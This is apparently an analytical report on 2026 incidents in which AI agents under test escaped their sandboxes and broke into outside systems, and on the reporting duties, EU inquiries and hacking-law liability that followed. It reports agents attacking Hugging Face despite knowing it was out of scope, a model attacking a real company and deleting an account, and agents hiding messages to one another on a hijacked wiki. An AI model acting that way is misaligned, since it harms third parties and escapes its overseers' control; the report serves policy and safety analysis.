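PyPI's existing defences removed Mythos 5's malicious package, and Anthropic's account mentions no later change at the registry. Security companies can fix the weakness that let the model into one company's database by keeping credentials that are useful elsewhere off any scanner that opens unknown software.

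### Outside checks and later incidents

No outsider has published a test of OpenAI's new sandboxes or alerts. The security company CrowdStrike checked key findings and helped identify improvements, but as part of OpenAI's own response. Wijk and colleagues did not assess the remedies, which were outside the scope of their investigation. METR's investigation of Anthropic's intrusions might provide an outside check, but METR had not listed a report from it by November 23. AISI's October study is the best outside evidence so far, though it tested how models behave rather than whether a developer could contain them or notice an attack.

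The most recent known intrusions by models under test date from July, before most of these changes. The lack of known later cases is encouraging but weak evidence that the changes work, because Anthropic's January intrusion went unnoticed for about seven months. A similar intrusion in October could still be undiscovered.

Better isolation of developers' tests would not have prevented the largest known incident since then, the Binance theft of October 29, in which attackers hijacked an internal tool. Models have become harder to hijack through planted instructions. In OpenAI's tests, the share of such attacks that succeeded fell from 3.77% with Sol to 0.21% with Astra. OpenAI trained Astra with an automated attacker similar to the one used in the tests, so new attacks may succeed more often. Greater resistance might have made little difference at Binance, where the attackers used the tool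 from an employee's computer and their requests could have looked legitimate. Limiting what the tool could do on other employees' machines would have protected Binance more directly.

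## Reporting duties, liability and government action, July to December 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic chose when to tell the public about their models' intrusions, but the European Union and California required the largest AI developers to report certain serious incidents to government authorities. California's law did not cover the break-in at Hugging Face, and lawyers disagree about whether the EU's did.

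### What the EU requires developers to report

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act applies to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, which the Act classes as posing "systemic risk". According to KultureGeek, these developers must assess and reduce the risks of developing the models, document their safety tests and report serious incidents. The reports go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises such models. Article 55 requires developers to report "without undue delay", as quoted in act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, but sets no deadline in days.

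The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) has exact deadlines. Developers choose whether to sign it, and OpenAI and Anthropic both have. The time starts when a developer becomes aware that its model was involved:

| What the model led to, directly or indirectly | Deadline for the first report |
| --- | --- |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
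| A serious cybersecurity breach, including a cyberattack | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report must identify the model, the victims and the chain of events, as far as the developer knows them. The developer then updates it at least every four weeks and sends a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving the incident.

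The break-in at Hugging Face was clearly a serious cybersecurity breach. OpenAI learned of its models' role on July 20, so the code gave it until July 25 to report the breach. Anthropic had identified three intrusions by July 24, which gave it until July 29 at the latest. According to The Indian Express, Commission officials said on July 31 that both companies had told them about the incidents privately before the public knew. OpenAI went public on July 21, so its briefing was in time. Anthropic went public on July 30, so whether it met the deadline depends on the date of its briefing, which neither side has published. It is also unclear whether these briefings contained everything a first report should.

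The five-day reporting deadline starts only when a developer becomes aware of an incident, so it does little to make developers look for incidents. For Anthropic's January intrusion, the five days would have started in August, when the company found it. The code tells developers to keep track of relevant information and to check police reports, news and social media, but it sets no deadline for finding an incident.

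It also has no deadline for a near miss, which at most requires the developer to reassess its own safety framework. The notes that OpenAI's agents left one another in May would probably have counted as a near miss if OpenAI had recognised what they could lead to.

In the spring, OpenAI's agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, writing about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on September 5. OpenAI also filed an incident report with the Commission, which would not say when it received the report, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. The agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm, so none of the four reporting deadlines clearly applies. OpenAI has not said which obligation it thought it was meeting.

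### Does the Act cover a test before release?

Article 2(8) of the Act excludes research, testing and development done before a model goes on the market or into service. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that the reporting duty therefore probably did not apply to the Hugging Face case. The model mainly responsible was unreleased, the test was internal, and the duty in Article 55 concerns models that are on the market. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model, as reproduced in SpringLex's *Article 3 Definitions*, supports this reading because it excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market.

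The Commission reads the exemption more narrowly. An official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that the Act applies once a model gets out of the test environment and affects the EU market. The official gave Hugging Face as an example. People familiar with the Commission's plans gave Bloomberg a somewhat different theory, that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

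The Commission can also point to its own guidelines. According to Freshfields, they require developers to manage risks over a model's whole lifecycle, starting with the first large pre-training run. The code of practice also mentions development before a model is on the market. But Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, warns against confusing what a developer must do early on for a model that the Act covers with whether the Act covers a model that never leaves the company. The lifecycle rule helps the Commission with a model such as Mythos 5, which Anthropic later released, but much less with OpenAI's research prototype, which never went on sale.

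Writing before the incidents, Pistillo of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research considered the second question open. The Act mentions only placing general-purpose models on the market, not putting them into service within the company. Pistillo thinks this gap matters little in practice, because companies usually build a model into a larger system before using it, and the Act does cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use in the EU. He adds that if the strongest internal models were exempt, the Act would regulate weaker internal systems but not the more dangerous ones. This is a good argument about what the law should cover, but it may not establish a duty to report, because the code's reporting rules concern models, not systems.

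Article 2(6) separately exempts models that a company develops and uses solely for scientific research. OpenAI would have trouble relying on this exemption. Pistillo compares it with the EU's rules on chemicals, which are less strict on small, controlled experiments than on research aimed at a product. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents, partly to learn what its future products could do, and lost control of them. Article 2(8) is more useful to the company because it also covers product testing, and Pistillo accepts that it arguably exempts tests run before a model is used internally.

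GPT-5.6 Sol's involvement in the attack weakens OpenAI's position, because an exemption for work done before release does not easily fit a model that was already on sale. OpenAI could reply that Sol played only a small part, but the code also covers indirect involvement.

On the wording alone, OpenAI has the stronger argument about its prototype, and the Commission has the stronger one about Sol. Anthropic's position may differ between intrusions because the January run used an unfinished version of Opus 4.6. No court has ruled on these questions. Küsters wants the Commission to state how developers should report incidents that occur in tests before release, and notes that independent aviation accident investigators also cover test flights.

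### The Commission's inquiries

On August 2, the Commission gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Just before the change, Fortune (2026) reported that the AI Office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies and that the Commission may interview a company's staff during an investigation.

The Commission's first step was to send information requests to more than 30 AI companies in the US, Europe and Asia. It had done so by August 26, according to Borak (2026), in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*. It did not name the companies at first, but on October 9 Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for digital technology, said they included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, according to dpa's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). In the requests,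 the Commission asked how the companies used outside experts to test their models and how they monitored the models after release.

The Commission then asked about the incidents themselves on November 6. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the two companies had filed incident reports, but that the Commission still lacked an overall picture. It wanted to know how many incidents had occurred, which had happened in Europe and which models were involved. Virkkunen said the Commission had learned of some cases from the press, and that the companies did not always know what their agents were doing. Bloomberg's sources dated the questions about the breaches to October, so the Commission may have contacted the companies about them earlier.

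The companies replied on November 24, according to KultureGeek. On December 4, Bloomberg reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month, though the decision could slip to January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies. As of December 4, the Commission had not announced a formal investigation, although some earlier headlines had described the requests as an investigation.

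The Next Web points out that the Commission can also fine a company for supplying incomplete information. OpenAI and Anthropic sell models that the Act covers, so they have a reason to answer fully even if they believe the tests were exempt. A formal case could worsen relations with the United States, where President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies.

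### California and New York

California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. The deadline is 24 hours if developers believe there is an imminent threat of death or injury, and fines can reach $1 million per violation, according to CalMatters (2025).

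The definition is narrow. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) lists three kinds of incident:

- someone obtains or alters a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) without permission, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk comes true and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury

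A catastrophic risk is one that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The law also covers some dangerously deceptive behaviour by models outside evaluations.

OpenAI lost control of its agents in July, but nobody died or was injured, and no known estimate of the damage comes near $1 billion. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told a state hearing on August 10 that the hack "did not meet the threshold", Mission Local reports. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* adds that the law expressly excludes safety evaluations like the one OpenAI was running. The lack of physical harm seems enough by itself, so a developer would probably not have had to report the incident even if a released model had broken into Hugging Face in the same way while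 working for a customer.

Legislators had made this choice deliberately. An analysis by the California Legislature lists changes to the bill that limited some kinds of incident to those that actually result in harm, and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, but since the attack it has called for a stronger SB 53.

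SB 53 does cover unreleased models in one respect, by requiring large developers to send the state a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from using their models internally, according to the California Legislature. These summaries are confidential, so the public cannot tell whether any of them mentioned the possibility of agents breaking out of a test. A report under the 15-day rule would also go to the state, not the public.

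New York's RAISE Act gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, so it does not cover the incidents of 2026. Its final version closely follows California's law, so it probably also excludes intrusions that hurt nobody.

### Whose intent counts

The main American law against hacking is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). It generally applies to someone who intentionally accesses a computer without authorisation, and allows criminal charges and lawsuits by victims. Schneier asked why the government was not charging OpenAI under the act, and suggested that the same attack by a Chinese company's model would have been an international crisis.

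Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (*AI Gone Rogue*, 2026) think there is a plausible case for prosecution. They rely on a provision against intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation and recklessly causing damage as a result. A prosecutor could argue that it was reckless to have a highly capable model practise hacking with its safeguards off and a link to the outside world. But the wording they quote applies recklessness to the damage and requires the access to be intentional. OpenAI's staff did not intend anyone to access Hugging Face.

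The precedents that Cohen and colleagues cite have the same limit, because in each case the defendant intended the access, though he or it did not need to intend the harm. Robert Morris wrote and released the 1988 worm to enter other people's computers, and a court upheld his conviction although the worm spread without further direction from him. In a 2021 case, a court let a claim proceed against Porsche over a software update that the company meant to send but that unintentionally damaged a car's system.

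Above the Law, a legal news site, argues that OpenAI's models deliberately tried to get into Hugging Face, and that the statute requires nothing more. This is a fair description of the agents, since many of them acknowledged that the attack was out of scope. But a prosecutor cannot charge a model, so the case would have to be against OpenAI, and a court would have to treat the models' intent as the company's. American courts often attribute an employee's intent to the employer when the employee breaks the law at work, but none has yet done so with an AI model.

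The closest ruling came on August 4, in Amazon's lawsuit against Perplexity, whose AI agent shops on Amazon's website for customers. The federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit held that a user who gave the agent a task there had "accessed" Amazon's computers and Perplexity had not, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) reports that the court also urged caution in extending an anti-hacking law to new technologies.

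This ruling should help developers in cases of misuse, because it focuses on the person who gave the orders. It helps less in a test, where the developer or its testing partner is the user. Perplexity's customers had asked for what the agent did, so the ruling does not settle cases where nobody asked for the agent's actions, such as when OpenAI's agents entered Hugging Face.

### The Opus 4.7 run as a test case

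The difficulty is greatest in the run where Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared a fictional target's name. Anthropic asked for a break-in, so people did intend the model to access something. But the staff meant a simulated machine that they were entitled to attack, and they believed the model could reach nothing else. No one was reading the model's output when it wrote that it had found a real website with real users.

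If only people's intent counts, the main CFAA offences did not take place, because nobody intentionally entered the real company's system without permission. If the model's reasoning counts as Anthropic's, nearly all the elements of those offences are present: access, lack of permission, information obtained and, because the model deleted an account, arguably damage.

A defence lawyer could still argue about what the model knew. In Anthropic's replays, it usually said it had permission, but it never said so when asked about a real company's production system. A human defendant who gave both answers might look wilfully blind, meaning they had avoided confirming a fact they suspected. Alston & Bird's *Autonomous Hacking* (2026) notes that courts can treat wilful blindness as equivalent to knowledge.

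The law firm applies the idea of wilful blindness to companies, not to models. It thinks intent will be hard to prove when an agent does something that neither its developer nor its operator could have anticipated. Intent could be easier to prove if the operator had ignored warnings, disabled safety controls or knowingly given the agent too many permissions. OpenAI had disabled safeguards, and it let the test continue after the alert of June 27. But its staff investigated that alert rather than avoiding the facts. They knew a good deal but underestimated its seriousness, which looks more like negligence than wilful blindness.

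British law leads to a similar result. The basic offence under the Computer Misuse Act 1990 requires intent to secure unauthorised access. Mishcon de Reya's *OpenAI’s Autonomous AI Intrusion into Hugging Face* (2026) describes a possible gap where someone recklessly or negligently releases a system that causes harm. The law firm published it on July 23. Two days later, the UK AI Security Institute began the test in which Mythos 5 attacked two software developers, although the institute had not asked its agents to attack anyone outside the exercise.

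### Negligence and contracts

Negligence would probably be easier for victims to prove, since it does not require intent. They would have to show that the company failed to take precautions against harm it could have foreseen, according to legal experts cited in Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*. Alston & Bird describe a recent California law under which a defendant in a civil case generally cannot escape liability just because the AI acted autonomously. The victim still has to prove that the company was at fault.

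Seldo, in *Did OpenAI hack Hugging Face or didn't they?*, argues that the paper on ExploitGym, a hacking benchmark, gave OpenAI fair warning. In that paper, GPT-5.5 often used flaws other than the assigned one. This is fairly weak evidence, because looking for another flaw in an assigned exercise is very different from attacking a stranger. OpenAI's records would be more useful to a claimant, because they show agents using strangers' Hugging Face credentials in May and taking over Artifactory, the shared package service, in June. OpenAI could answer that, before resuming testing, it had repaired the flaw it knew about. A court would then have to decide whether that repair was a reasonable precaution when the service could still reach the internet.

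Anthropic had fewer warnings before its first three intrusions, and it did not know the connection was open. Any developer or tester whose model does the same thing now will find it much harder to claim that nobody could have expected it.

A claimant must also show a loss. The CFAA lets victims recover the cost of investigating and repairing a break-in if it exceeds a minimum amount. Hugging Face rebuilt machines and hired forensic specialists, so it could probably show substantial costs. The organisations that had not noticed Anthropic's models would have less to claim, unless their own customers were harmed.

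Contracts mostly determine which of the companies that ran a test has to pay. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular has published their agreement, so outsiders cannot tell which of them had promised to keep the tests offline. The agreement would not normally stop a victim from suing either company, because the victim never signed it.

Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record every decision to reduce safeguards, including who approved it and what containment they relied on. Such a record can help a company defend against a charge of recklessness, but it can also support one. If OpenAI kept a note of why the on-call staff let the test continue on June 27, it would be among the first documents a claimant requested.

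As of early December, no prosecution or lawsuit over an unintended intrusion appears to have been made public. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, has announced an investigation into the OpenAI hack, and Virkkunen said in November that several US states were investigating. An OpenAI spokesperson said in July that the company had communicated with law enforcement, according to KQED. Hugging Face did not threaten to sue.

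Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on June 2, directs the attorney general to prioritise cases against anyone who "utilizes AI" to access or damage computers illegally. This makes a case against someone like the person who attacked the Mexican government more likely. But the order does not widen the CFAA, as Alston & Bird point out, so it does not resolve the question of intent for OpenAI.

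### Congress and the staff letter

Members of Congress demanded key records of the Hugging Face incident from OpenAI but received little, according to Mission Local. Three proposals for regulating the most advanced models were before Congress in early December, and none had become law. All three would set up government evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models, according to a comparison by the newsletter Transformer.

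The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, addresses the intrusions most directly. It would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, so a victim in Hugging Face's position would not have to prove what anyone at the developer intended. It would also place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might see an alert like the one on June 27. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start.

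The MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. That requirement alone would not have prevented the July attack, which happened during a test and mostly involved a model that OpenAI never released. Approval would also depend on tests of dangerous abilities, the kind that went wrong in July, so a law like this needs rules for containing those tests. The revised FRONTIER Act would not directly supply such rules because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

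Some of the pressure on lawmakers came from AI company employees. By September, more than 1,000 of them at leading companies had signed "Pacing the Frontier", a letter calling for slower development of the technology. Wiener and other state lawmakers made a similar call on September 3. A slower pace would give developers more time to fix their test environments before the next model is ready, but it would not require them to report tests that go wrong, which is the purpose of the reporting laws.
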